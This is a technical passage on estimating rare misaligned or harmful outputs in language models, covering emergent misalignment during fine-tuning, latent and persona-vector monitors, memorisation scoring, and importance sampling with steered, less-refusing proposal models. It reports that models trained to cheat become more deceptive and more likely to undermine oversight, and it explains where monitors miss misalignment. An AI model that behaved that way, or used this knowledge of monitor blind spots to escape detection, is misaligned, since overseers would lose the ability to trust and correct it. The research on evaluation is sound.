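In 64% of such experiments, the first three checkpoints show no misaligned answers. The behaviour then seems to appear suddenly around step 300, although its rate has been growing at the same relative pace since the beginning. Measuring the early part of the curve would take hundreds of thousands of outputs per checkpoint. A sudden appearance can therefore mean that the rate has just become high enough for the sample to detect.

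Counting the answers that score below a threshold can also make a steady decline look sudden, because the count barely changes for most of the decline and then rises quickly. Suppose a model's alignment scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the average falls steadily during training. While the average falls from 90 to 60, the share of answers below 30 stays under 0.2%. The share is 2% at an average of 50, 16% at 40, and 50% at 30. The exact threshold matters much less if nearly all answers are either clearly fine or clearly malicious. Plotting the average score next to the share helps to distinguish this case from a gradual decline across all answers. A threshold can't explain the decline in DeepSeek-V3.1, because Schreiber and Goldstein used average scores.

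How incoherent answers are counted also affects the curve. Suppose a checkpoint gives malicious answers 20% of the time, harmless ones 40% of the time and gibberish the rest of the time. If gibberish counts as not misaligned, the rate is 20%. Wang and colleagues instead sampled again whenever an answer was garbled, off-topic, absurd or a refusal, which would give 33% here. If the model becomes less coherent during training, the first method can show a falling rate while the second shows a rising one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that coherence declined in all eight of its models.

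Widely spaced measurements hide how long a change took. If Rao and colleagues measured once every 125 steps, a rise that lasted 100 steps could look instantaneous, and a rise followed by a recovery could go unnoticed. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, even four steps cover 512 examples, nearly a tenth of the training data. A developer who sees a jump can go back and evaluate any checkpoints saved in between.

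The start of misalignment also depends on how researchers define it. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the latest checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not significantly worse than the secure-code one, and recommended stopping training there. But the test can miss a real difference. A comparison of misalignment rates using 720 independent answers from each model would fail to detect a rise from 1% to 3% more than 20% of the time.

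Taking the latest checkpoint that passes the test makes this worse. Suppose misalignment has begun and the test has an 80% chance of detecting it at each of the next four checkpoints. There is then a 59% chance that at least one passes by luck, making misalignment appear to start later than it did. A safer rule would be to choose the last checkpoint before the first significant difference and take a much larger sample from it.

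### Looking inside the model instead

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. If a particular pattern in the activations correlates with misalignment, a researcher can measure that pattern on a few dozen texts instead of generating hundreds of answers.

Wang and colleagues searched for such patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a small number of recognisable components, called latents. Their autoencoder chose these from 2.1 million latents. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data, picked out the latents whose activity had increased most, and tested which ones caused misalignment by strengthening or weakening them. The "toxic persona" latent, which responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, had the largest effect. Strengthening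 it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. The change in its average activity over 44 prompts perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in their main comparison.

Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of good and bad examples to see whether the latent gives an early warning. The latent's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. These were separate models trained on different data, so the result doesn't show that the latent's activity rises before the score within a training run. When they retrained a misaligned model on good examples, the latent's activity and the misalignment score fell together.

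The misalignment rate may also have risen along with the latent, but by too little for the sample to detect. In the retraining experiment, 35 steps on secure code reduced the score to 0.1%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a single ambiguous case. If that means one answer, the sample contained roughly 1,000 answers. With samples of that size, a score of 0% only rules out rates above about 0.3%. The latent would still be useful as a warning, since confirming such a small change by sampling would take many more answers.

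Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are a simpler version of the same idea. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that the researchers prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and used the difference between the activations as the trait's direction. They found that movement along this direction predicted how fine-tuning changed the model's personality.

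*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a reconstructed "evil" vector as a detector at successive checkpoints. Building the vector took 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful responses for each model. Those 2,000 responses are as many as a developer would generate by sampling 400 outputs at each of five checkpoints. With the settings that gave the fewest false alarms, the detector wrongly flagged 8.4% of the cases without misalignment and missed 15% to 17% of those with it. A monitor that combined seven traits had a better balance of false alarms and misses.

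At these error rates, the detector's alarms are less reliable when misalignment is uncommon. If 10 of 100 checkpoints are misaligned, the detector raises about eight or nine correct alarms and seven or eight false ones. If only one is misaligned, fewer than one alarm in ten is correct.

Other internal signals tracked the misalignment rate less well. Turner and colleagues had reported that the direction of training changed suddenly at about the time misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues looked for this change by comparing how the trained parameters moved just before and just after each step. They found a spike at around step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't match the changes in the misalignment rate, and the later phases had no such spike.

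### Why the signal doesn't give a probability

Estimating a rate from an internal signal requires calibration. A researcher measures the signal and the sampled rate in many models, then fits a curve that relates the two. The curve applies only to the behaviour the judge counted, and only if new models resemble those used to fit it.

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks. The toxic persona latent became more active, but the score on their main misalignment test stayed at 0%, even though the model had become more likely to deceive users and undermine oversight. The increased activity was a valid reason for suspicion, but a calibration based on the main test would have wrongly predicted malicious answers and couldn't have estimated the rate of deception.

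They also found the opposite pattern after fine-tuning on some datasets written by people. Misalignment scores were moderate to high, mostly in models that had also become incoherent. The toxic persona latent was barely active in these models, so a developer relying on it would have missed the problem.

Different behaviours depend on different latents. Strengthening the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend illegal actions more often but didn't make it less accurate, whereas strengthening a latent for sarcasm led to factual errors. A later OpenAI post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, adds that other latents become less active when a model is misaligned, so a rise in one latent is only part of the signal.

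The training method can reverse the signal. Many of these studies use low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) finds that low-rank adaptation moves Qwen2.5 towards a misalignment direction, while full fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters, moves it away. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which pushing a model away from the direction during full fine-tuning raised its misalignment rate from about 24% to 51%. Full fine-tuning doesn't always reverse the signal, since Wang and colleagues used it on GPT-4o and their latent rose. But someone who calibrated a signal on one training method could mistake a rise in misalignment for a fall when using another.

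The latent's average activity over 44 prompts, like an average rate, can't show whether the risk is spread evenly across questions or concentrated in one, even when the behaviour and training method are the same.

A signal is hardest to calibrate for rare behaviour. To learn what level of the signal corresponds to a rate of 0.1%, an evaluator needs models with known rates near 0.1%, and measuring each rate to within 10% takes 100,000 outputs. Extending a curve fitted to models with rates of 5% to 50% would be a guess. The signal is therefore more useful for deciding where to sample than for estimating rates. An evaluator could compute it at every checkpoint and draw a large sample wherever it changes. They would also need to sample some checkpoints where it doesn't change, to find out how often it misses a problem.

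## Scoring known texts instead of sampling new ones

Internal signals take little compute but don't give a probability. If the evaluator already knows a bad output word for word, scoring it gives the exact probability that the model will write it. This takes one forward pass, after which the token probabilities are multiplied together. If the tokens of a three-token reply have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01, the model writes that reply once in 1,000 tries on average.

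### Passages that models have memorised

Researchers have mostly used scoring to study memorised training text, because they know exactly which words to look for. A memorised passage might contain someone's phone number or a page of a copyrighted novel. The standard test prompts the model with the start of a passage and checks whether its greedy continuation matches the original. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) replaces this yes-or-no result with the probability of sampling the exact original continuation.

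In one of their examples, the greedy test missed a 50-token continuation that Pythia 12B, a freely downloadable model, had a 16.2% chance of reproducing in full with random sampling. Each of the first 36 tokens was the model's most likely choice, but the 37th was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding produced a different token and never returned to the original text.

The probability p of a text also determines how many outputs someone must sample to see it. Seeing it at least once with probability q takes

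n = log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

outputs. For a 95% chance, that is 17 outputs if p is 16.2%, and 2,995 if p is 0.001. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the observed frequencies matched. The check took 250,000 outputs, whereas scoring the same passages takes 250 forward passes.

They then scored 10,000 emails from the archive of the energy company Enron, which was part of Pythia's training data. With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the continuations, but unlimited sampling would reproduce up to 9.04%. The greedy figure can also be too high for someone who makes only a few attempts, because the share of emails with at least an even chance of being reproduced reached 1.3% only after about 17 attempts per email.

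Cooper, Lemley and colleagues applied the same measure to 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They started a new passage every ten characters, gave the model the first 50 tokens as a prompt and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. *The Great Gatsby* provides about 27,000 such passages. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric mean of about 87% per token.

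The table gives the share of two novels that such passages covered for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

| Minimum probability of a passage | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 75.4% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 43.3% | 0.1% |

The model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages across the whole collection these books came from. As with harmful prompts, the average can be low even when the rate for particular items is very high.

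To check that they were measuring memorisation, Cooper and colleagues also scored novels published after the models' training. In one novel, excluding the copyright notice and famous quotations, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had a probability of roughly 1 in 10 quadrillion. Scoring that passage takes one forward pass, while seeing it by sampling would take about 30 quadrillion outputs.

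The study consisted of more than 3,000 experiments and took 394 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or about three hours per experiment. Sampling would have required about 3,000 outputs per passage just to detect passages at the 0.1% threshold, which comes to 81 million outputs for *The Great Gatsby* and one model.

### Token probabilities and decoding settings

Scoring requires the model's token probabilities. A developer has them for every checkpoint, and anyone can compute them for a model whose parameters are public. Someone who can only use a model through a chat window usually sees just the text, so they have to sample.

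The evaluator also has to apply the decoding settings that users will have, because the model's raw probabilities can be too low or too high for those settings. Both memorisation studies used top-k sampling with k = 40, which allows only the 40 most likely tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. If those 40 tokens have a combined probability of 98% at every step, the rescaling makes a 50-token text 2.7 times as likely. But if any token in the text is outside the top 40, the whole text has a probability of zero.

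*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the formula from models that generate text from left to right to models that fill in a text over several steps. The calculation multiplies together each token's probability at the step where the model fills it in.

### Fixed texts at every checkpoint

Hayes and colleagues suggest that future work could measure harmful texts in the same way. Scoring a collection of 1,000 harmful replies at 100 checkpoints would take 100,000 forward passes. Sampling 50,000 outputs at each checkpoint, as in the SmolLM example, would produce 5 million outputs and take 100 million forward passes at 20 tokens per output.

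Scoring takes about a fiftieth as much arithmetic as sampling for texts of the same length. Counting passes overstates the difference, making it look a thousandfold. Scoring also leaves less work for the judge, since the developer only has to check the 1,000 texts once.

The scores have no sampling error, so they can reveal changes far too small for sampling to detect. If training reduces a text's probability from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion, the scores will show it, although a sample of 50,000 outputs from either checkpoint would almost certainly not contain the text.

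However, a large change in the score needn't mean a large change in behaviour. If training lowers the probability of every token in a 50-token text by a tenth, the probability of the whole text falls by a factor of about 200. A change in writing style could easily cause such a drop without making the model any less likely to help with a harmful request. Scoring harmless texts of similar length and style at the same checkpoints would help distinguish a change in style from a change in behaviour. If their probabilities fall just as much, the change is probably one of style.

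### Why known texts give only a lower bound

For a given prompt, the probabilities of the known bad texts add up to a lower bound on the rate of bad outputs. This bound can be far below the true rate, because a harmful reply can usually be worded in a great many ways. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions 1% of the time, in any of ten trillion equally likely wordings. Each wording has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, so a thousand known ones add up to 10⁻¹², which is one ten-billionth of the true rate.

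A bound this loose could still be useful for following a trend if all the wordings became rarer together, but training can suppress the known texts while their paraphrases stay as likely as before or become more likely. The risk is especially high if developers train the model to avoid the same texts they use for scoring. The probability that the known texts lose goes to other outputs, which may include paraphrases. If the known texts became a thousand times rarer while the overall rate of dangerous instructions rose from 1% to 2%, the scores would improve greatly even though the model had become worse. How often training has this effect is unclear.

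Even for memorised passages, scoring only the exact text can underestimate the risk of extraction. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, also counted continuations that differed from the original by at most five token edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions). With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* fell below the 0.1% threshold for an exact copy but exceeded it once near-copies were included. For 1,289 of them, the exact copy had zero probability under top-k sampling. In one case, the near-copy differed only by a space after a dash and had a probability of about 78%.

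Scoring every near-copy separately isn't practical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, changing up to two tokens of a 50-token text gives more than a trillion versions. Cooper and colleagues instead look for the most likely ones with a form of beam search.

1. Start from the prompt and extend it with each of the 40 likeliest tokens.
2. Keep the 20 most probable partial texts and extend each of those with its own 40 likeliest tokens.
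3. Repeat the second step until the texts have 50 tokens, and keep all 800 candidates from the last step.
4. Discard those that differ from the original by more than five edits, and add up the exact probabilities of the rest.

The sum is again a lower bound, because the search may have dropped some near-copies. For one *Gatsby* passage with a probability of about 1%, the sum was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 sampled outputs. The table compares the methods for a probability of 0.001.

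| Method | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 1 forward pass | Exact probability of one wording |
| Beam search | About 20 outputs | Lower bound for all near-copies |
| Sampling, to detect | 2,995 outputs | 95% chance of at least one hit |
| Sampling, to measure | 100,000 outputs | Relative standard error of 10% |

Beam search suits memorised text because the model puts most of its probability on a few continuations. A 50-token text with a probability of 0.001 can have at most three tokens with a probability of 0.1 or less. A harmful reply in the model's own words usually has several plausible tokens at many steps, so no single wording is likely. Even the 800 most likely wordings may have a total probability close to zero. Cooper and colleagues leave using their method during training to future work.

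### Adding up the chances of a token that never appears

Yang and colleagues needed accurate reference probabilities for very rare events to test the importance-sampling method described in the next section. Their main events had the form "this token appears somewhere in the output". They combined scoring with sampling because too many texts contain a given token to list and score them all, and plain sampling would almost never produce one.

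They sampled ordinary outputs from the model and recorded the probability of the target token v at every step. Each output y contributes the sum of these probabilities up to the target's first appearance:

contribution of y = the sum of p(v | x, y₁, …, y_{ℓ−1}) over all steps ℓ at which v has not yet appeared

The estimate is the average contribution. Suppose the target is "wolf", the prompt is "Once upon a time", and the model writes three tokens. The numbers below are invented.

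| Sampled output | Chance of "wolf" at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the old man | 0.00001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.00601 |
| the wolf was | 0.00001 | 0.002 | not counted | 0.00201 |
| there was a | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |

The average is about 0.0027. Counting hits would give one in three, because "wolf" appears in one of the three outputs. That output contributes less to the average than "the old man", where "wolf" was a more likely next word but the software drew a different one. Each output contributes the sum of the target's probabilities at each step, and drawing the target only ends the sum.

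The method is correct on average because the target can appear for the first time at only one step. The probability that it appears at all is therefore the sum, over all steps, of the probability that it first appears at that step. Given the text so far, the probability of a first appearance at the next step is p(v | x, y₁, …, y_{ℓ−1}) if the target hasn't appeared yet, and zero if it has. Without the stopping rule, the sum would give the expected number of times the target appears, which is higher than the probability that it appears at least once.

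The exact calculation for DistilGPT2's two-token outputs used the same sum, but followed every harmless first token. Sampling the beginnings instead adds some random error but makes the method practical for longer outputs.

Yang and colleagues estimate a probability of 3.97 × 10⁻⁹ for their rarest GPT-2 Small event, the appearance of the token "ThumbnailImage" within fifty tokens. They used 1,024,000 outputs and report a relative standard error of 0.74%. A sample of that size would contain the token about 0.004 times on average, so counting hits would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero. Matching their precision by counting would have required about 4.6 trillion outputs. At their measured speed, generating 1,024,000 outputs takes six and a half hours, and generating 4.6 trillion would take more than 3,300 years.

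Generating each batch of fifty-token outputs took fifty passes, and scoring it added only one. The same outputs also provide an estimate for every other token in the vocabulary.

This would greatly reduce the number of outputs needed to follow a word list through training. With a list of single tokens, such as the 19 in the DistilGPT2 experiment, each step adds the combined probability of all the listed tokens to the sum, which stops when any of them appears. If the contributions at each checkpoint varied as much as they did for "ThumbnailImage", 5,600 outputs per checkpoint would give a relative standard error of 10%. Following 100 checkpoints would then take 560,000 outputs, even at a rate of 4 in a billion. Counting hits at that rate would take 25 billion outputs per checkpoint to reach the same error.

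The saving is smaller when the target depends on something rare happening first. For the words "the", "was" and "connect" in that order, an output adds nothing to the estimate until the first two have appeared. With 512,000 outputs, the relative standard error was 7.16%, although this event is about 300 times as common as "ThumbnailImage". Counting hits would still have given a much larger relative standard error, about 125%.

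The method is hardly better than counting when a token is almost certain in one rare context and almost impossible elsewhere, such as the second half of a rare name. Nearly all of the estimate then comes from the few outputs that contain the first half. If the sample contains none, the estimate and its standard error will both be far too low, because the sampled contributions are all close to zero.

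### Why this doesn't work for a judge of meaning

When a word list defines bad outputs, a single token can make an output bad regardless of what follows. The evaluator can therefore read the probability of a bad output's first forbidden word directly from the model. A judge that evaluates meaning needs the complete text, because an output may begin with dangerous instructions and end in a refusal, or begin with a refusal and then give the instructions. Under such a judge, no fixed set of next tokens makes an output bad, so the evaluator can't add up their probabilities.

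The evaluator could instead try to calculate, for each unfinished text, the probability that the finished output will be bad. Write this as g. For a text that is still incomplete,

g(text so far) = the sum of p(u | text so far) × g(text so far, followed by u) over all tokens u

and for a finished text g is 1 if the judge classes it as bad and 0 otherwise. Each value depends on the values for every possible next token, and so on to the end of the output. As Yang and colleagues point out, before the first token g is simply the rate that the evaluator wanted to know in the first place. Estimating g by sampling continuations from each unfinished text would bring back the rare hits.

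The evaluator can do the calculation for the last token alone by generating the rest of the output, trying every possible last token and having the judge assess each result. But this takes 50,257 verdicts per output, one for each possible token, and the last token seldom decides whether a long reply is harmful.

Even with a classifier as simple as the profanity one that Yang and colleagues used, no single token settles the result, because a later token with a negative weight can bring the total back below the threshold. For these events, they went back to counting hits. With ten-token outputs, the relative standard error was 15%, twenty times the error for "ThumbnailImage", even though the event was more than 20,000 times as common.

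## Sampling from an altered model and reweighting

When a judge has to read the whole text, the evaluator needs complete outputs, but these don't have to come from the original model. Importance sampling draws them from a proposal model that writes bad outputs much more often. The evaluator can calculate any text's probability under both models, so they correct the count by weighting each bad output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal model. Uesato and colleagues used the same correction when they tested their agents mainly in risky starting situations, but here the evaluator changes the model and keeps the prompt the same.

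### How the correction works

Write μ for the original model's rate of bad outputs, p(y) for the probability that it writes output y, and q(y) for the probability that the proposal writes y. Multiplying and dividing by q(y) changes nothing, so

μ = the sum of p(y) over all bad outputs = the sum of q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] over all bad outputs

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight w(y), with the proposal in place of the old checkpoint. The last sum is what the evaluator would get on average by drawing outputs from the proposal and giving each bad one the value w(y) and each harmless one the value 0. The estimate from N outputs is therefore

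μ̂ = (the sum of the weights of the hits) / N

Suppose the original model produces one particular insult once in a million outputs and the proposal produces it once in 100. The insult's weight is then 0.0001. A sample of 1,000 outputs from the proposal contains the insult about ten times, so its weights add up to about 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives about one in a million.

The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every bad output that the original model can. If the proposal gives a bad output zero probability, that output is never sampled, and the estimate leaves out its probability under the original model. Top-k sampling can cause this.

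The same identity works when the prompt is random. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) estimates how often a random prompt triggers a particular output. One of the methods in *low probability estimation in language models* changes the probability of each prompt token according to how strongly that token pushes the model towards the output, then reweights the prompts. In the 2024 experiments, importance sampling beat random sampling and tended to beat methods that extrapolate from the model's internal numbers.

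### Two proposals with the same hit rate

A proposal that produces many hits can still give a terrible estimate. Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

variance = (μ² / N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the proposal's rate of bad outputs. The first term is large if hits are rare. The second measures how unevenly the proposal has raised the probabilities of different bad outputs. To calculate χ², let s(y) be an output's share of all bad outputs from the original model, and t(y) its share of those from the proposal:

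χ² = the sum of s(y)² / t(y) over all bad outputs, minus 1

If the proposal makes every bad output more common by the same factor, the shares are equal and χ² is 0. Plain sampling is the case where that factor is 1, so r equals μ and the formula gives the usual relative standard error of about 1/√(Nμ).

Suppose only two outputs, A and B, are bad, and the original model produces one or the other once in 10,000 tries. The table compares the original model with an even proposal and a lopsided one.

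| | Original model | Even proposal | Lopsided proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.00009 | 0.45 | 0.499 |
| Probability of B | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.000001 |
| Weight of A | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00018 |
| Weight of B | 1 | 0.0002 | 10 |
| χ² | 0 | 0 | about 4,990 |
| Outputs for a 10% relative standard error | 1 million | 100 | 1 million |

Half of the outputs from the even proposal are hits, and the hits all have the same weight. Only the number of hits is random, so 100 outputs are enough.

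The lopsided proposal has almost the same hit rate, but it makes B rarer than it was originally. B is absent from 99.9% of samples of 1,000 outputs, and the estimate from those samples is about 0.00009. In the remaining 0.1%, B adds 10/1,000 to the estimate, which makes it about a hundred times too high. The estimates average to the right value, but a single estimate needs about a million outputs to be reliably close to it.

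Missing B does little harm here, because it accounts for only a tenth of the rate. If B had a probability of 0.00009 and A had 0.00001, nearly every small sample would give an estimate that is a tenth of the true rate. A relative standard error of 10% would then take 81 million outputs, 81 times as many as plain sampling.

The ideal proposal produces only bad outputs, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight is then exactly μ, so a single output gives the right answer. But building this proposal requires knowing μ, which is the number the evaluator wants to estimate.

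### Why a bad sample can look precise

An evaluator who draws 1,000 outputs from the lopsided proposal will usually see about 499 copies of A, all with the same weight, and no B. The standard error calculated from the sample is about 3% of the estimate, so the 95% interval runs from about 8.4 to 9.6 per 100,000 and excludes the true rate of 10. In the version where B is the common one, the interval is just as narrow, but the estimate is ten times too low.

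The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size, which measures how many equally weighted hits would be as informative as the actual ones:

effective sample size = (the sum of the weights)² / (the sum of the squared weights)

A hundred hits of equal weight have an effective sample size of 100. If one hit has a thousand times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size is about 1.2, because the estimate depends almost entirely on that hit. A low effective sample size is therefore a good reason to distrust an estimate.

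A high effective sample size is much weaker evidence. The 499 copies of A have equal weights, so their effective sample size is the full 499. In a sample large enough to contain B in its proper proportion, it would be only about one for every 5,000 hits. Yang and colleagues point out that the outputs that contribute most to the variance are those the proposal rarely produces, so they are also the most likely to be missing from a sample.

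Drawing some outputs from the original model limits the damage from a bad proposal. Suppose the software draws each output from the original with probability 0.1 and from the proposal otherwise, then calculates every weight from the combined probability. No weight can exceed 10, and the estimate never needs more than about ten times as many outputs as plain sampling for the same precision, although a sample can still miss B.

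It also helps to compare estimates from proposals built in different ways. If the estimates differ, the higher one deserves attention, because a proposal that misses bad outputs usually gives an estimate that is too low. A plain sample is only a rough check, because 10,000 clean outputs aren't enough to reliably distinguish a rate of 1 in a million from a rate of 2 in 10,000.

### One question at a time, with a less cautious model

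Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate harm probabilities for the StrongREJECT questions, which they had also tested with 10,000 outputs each from the unaltered models. They altered each of the five models to refuse harmful requests less often and used the altered versions as proposals. The alteration shifts the model's activations during generation and needs no further training.

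A stronger shift produces harmful outputs more often, but also makes them less like those the original model would write. The researchers therefore brought the proposal closer to the original. They could mix the two models' token probabilities at each step, and they could also let the original model write the rest of the output after a certain number of tokens. Those remaining tokens have the same probability under the proposal as under the original model, so they don't change the weight.

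The researchers used 10% of the questions, or about 31, to choose the strength of the shift, the proportion of the mixture and the point of the switch. They generated outputs with random settings and had the judge pick out the harmful ones. They then looked for the settings that made the harmful outputs most likely, giving more influence to outputs with larger weights. Testing another combination required only a forward pass for each existing output. They then used one combination per model for all 313 questions.

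Most importance sampling estimates from 1,000 outputs were close to plain sampling estimates from 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs overall. It could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from only 500 outputs, while a plain sample of that size would contain at least one bad output only about 5% of the time.

They also tested two kinds of misbehaviour on harmless questions, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For both sycophancy and hallucination, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer on these questions.

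The comparison is less convincing for very low rates. It leaves out every question with no harmful outputs among the 10,000 plain ones, about 82% of the questions for Olmo-3-7B and 26% for Llama-3.1-8B. The remaining low reference values are often too high. If a question's true rate is 1 in 100,000, the plain sample has about a 10% chance of containing a harmful output, which would make the reference value at least 1 in 10,000. A correct importance sampling estimate would then look at least ten times too low. Such questions could make the method seem worse than it is, but they also prevent the experiment from confirming very small estimates.

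For example, the method gives an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for the probability that Phi-4 answers harmfully when asked one question, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. Plain sampling would need about 600 billion outputs to have a good chance of producing even one harmful answer. The estimate of 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ for the question about xenophobic attitudes comes from the same method and has not been directly confirmed either. If the proposal rarely or never produces the kind of harmful answer Phi-4 is most likely to give to these questions, the true probabilities could be much higher.

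The evidence is better at the other end of the scale. Angell and colleagues drew 200 plain outputs for each of the rewordings that their method had rated most dangerous, and the shares of harmful outputs agreed well with the estimates. This comparison also left out cases with an estimate of zero.

The 10- to 20-fold saving is in the number of outputs. The saving in computing may be smaller, because mixing requires running both models at every step and choosing the settings takes additional outputs. The computing saving is larger if the judge uses most of the computing, since the judge reads only one text per output.

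Importance sampling doesn't remove the judge's false alarms, and a few can badly distort the estimate from a small sample. Suppose the proposal writes an ordinary refusal that the judge wrongly flags as harmful, and the original model is twice as likely to write the same refusal. Its weight is 2, so in a sample of 1,000 it adds 0.002 to the estimate. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, that addition is 20 times the true rate. A person can check for this quickly by reading the few flagged outputs with the largest weights.

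### Training a proposal for events that almost never happen

When bad outputs are much rarer, even a mildly altered model may produce too few of them to guide the choice of settings. Yang and colleagues designed Iterative Unalignment to work without any bad outputs to start with. It trains a copy of the model to make a specified event more likely, somewhat like the second model in RePULSe, which learned to write low-reward outputs.

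The training uses a score that can rise before the event first occurs. If the event is that a certain word appears, the score can be based on the probability the copy gives that word at each step, whether or not the software draws it. The score doesn't have to match the event exactly. If the event is that an agent gains special permissions and deletes important data, the score might reward any attempt to delete data. Some attempts would fail for lack of permission, but those outputs would only waste samples, because the judge still determines which outputs count as hits.

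A score that leaves out some of the ways an event can happen is more dangerous, because training may make those ways rarer, like output B in the lopsided proposal. In a small test, Yang and colleagues trained a proposal on the word "connect" and used it to estimate the probability of events that also required other words, or that other words could satisfy instead. The errors were larger for events that differed more from the one used in training.

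The training also penalises the proposal for departing from the original model's token probabilities, so that it does not concentrate on a few easy ways of producing the event. The software adjusts the penalty during training according to the effective sample size. A fixed penalty led to estimates that were far too low when it was too weak, and to many samples with no hits when it was too strong.

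Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most of the events were the appearance of a single token, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, and the researchers had accurate reference values for these from summing token probabilities. The table shows what it took on GPT-2 Small for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. Each row is an average over ten single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. The times for Iterative Unalignment include training the proposal.

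| Length of output | Plain sampling | Iterative Unalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 87 million outputs, 4.7 days | 349 outputs, 4 minutes |
| 30 tokens | 77 million outputs, 12 days | 255 outputs, 11 minutes |
| 50 tokens | 92 million outputs, 25 days | 1,103 outputs, 37 minutes |

Computing time fell by a factor of about 950 to 1,750. The reduction stayed above 800-fold at every plotted level of accuracy, down to an error of about a factor of three. But the saving in the number of outputs needed shrank as the accuracy requirement became stricter, which suggests that the weights were still quite uneven.

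After training, very small samples gave a rough estimate of the rate. For 60 GPT-2 Small events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the 95th-percentile error with 128 outputs averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 15. If the true rate is 1 in 100 million, most estimates will lie between about 1 in 1.5 billion and 1 in 7 million. That is too imprecise to tell whether training has halved the rate, but a plain sample of 128 outputs would almost certainly give an estimate of zero.

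Yang and colleagues measure errors on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold underestimate counts as much as a tenfold overestimate, because the variance can be misleading. An estimate of zero has a relative error of only 100%, while one a hundred times too high has an error of 9,900%. A method that nearly always gives estimates far too low can therefore appear to have a small average squared error if the test happens to contain none of its rare overestimates.

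### When training the proposal saves time

For more common events, training a proposal takes longer than plain sampling. Training one for GPT-2 Small takes as long as generating about 46,000 plain outputs. Plain sampling needs about 3/μ outputs to get the right order of magnitude for an event with rate μ, so the two methods take roughly the same time when μ is 1 in 15,000. The events below require several words to appear within ten tokens, either in the given order or in any order.

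| Event | Probability | Plain outputs | Outputs after training | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "people", in order | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 28,999 | 256 | none (takes 2.4 times as much) |
| "a", "the", "king", in order | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times less |
| "the", "was", "connect", any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 times less |
| "the", "was", "connect", in order | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times less |

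The savings are much smaller than for single tokens, partly because these events are more common. Any-order events were harder to estimate than ordered ones because the proposal has to cover every order in which the words can appear. If it favours one order, outputs with the words in a different order get large weights.

The profanity classifier is the closest of these tests to a real safety judge. With a threshold of 0.999, Iterative Unalignment reduced the number of ten-token outputs needed from 34,858 to 64 for GPT-2 Small, and from 47,311 to 384 for Gemma-2. But at the measured speeds, training the GPT-2 Small proposal takes about 213 seconds, while plain sampling takes about 160. For Gemma-2, training also takes slightly longer than plain sampling. The method would save time here only if profanity were rarer or the estimate had to be more accurate.

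The method works best on single-token events, where it is least needed. Adding up the token's probability at each step would give ThumbnailImage's rate of 4 in a billion to within 10% from about 5,600 ordinary outputs. Generating those outputs takes about two minutes, while training a proposal for outputs of the same length takes 18 minutes. Yang and colleagues chose these events because they could check the answers. The results are good evidence that the method can find extremely rare outputs, but weaker evidence that it can find every important way a model might give dangerous advice, since nobody has comparable reference values for that.

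Iterative Unalignment also did worse on the larger model. For single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, and outputs of ten tokens, it needed 1,445 outputs on Gemma-2 and 349 on GPT-2 Small. Yang and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be Gemma-2's vocabulary, which is about five times as large as GPT-2 Small's. Even Gemma-2 is small, so the experiment is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

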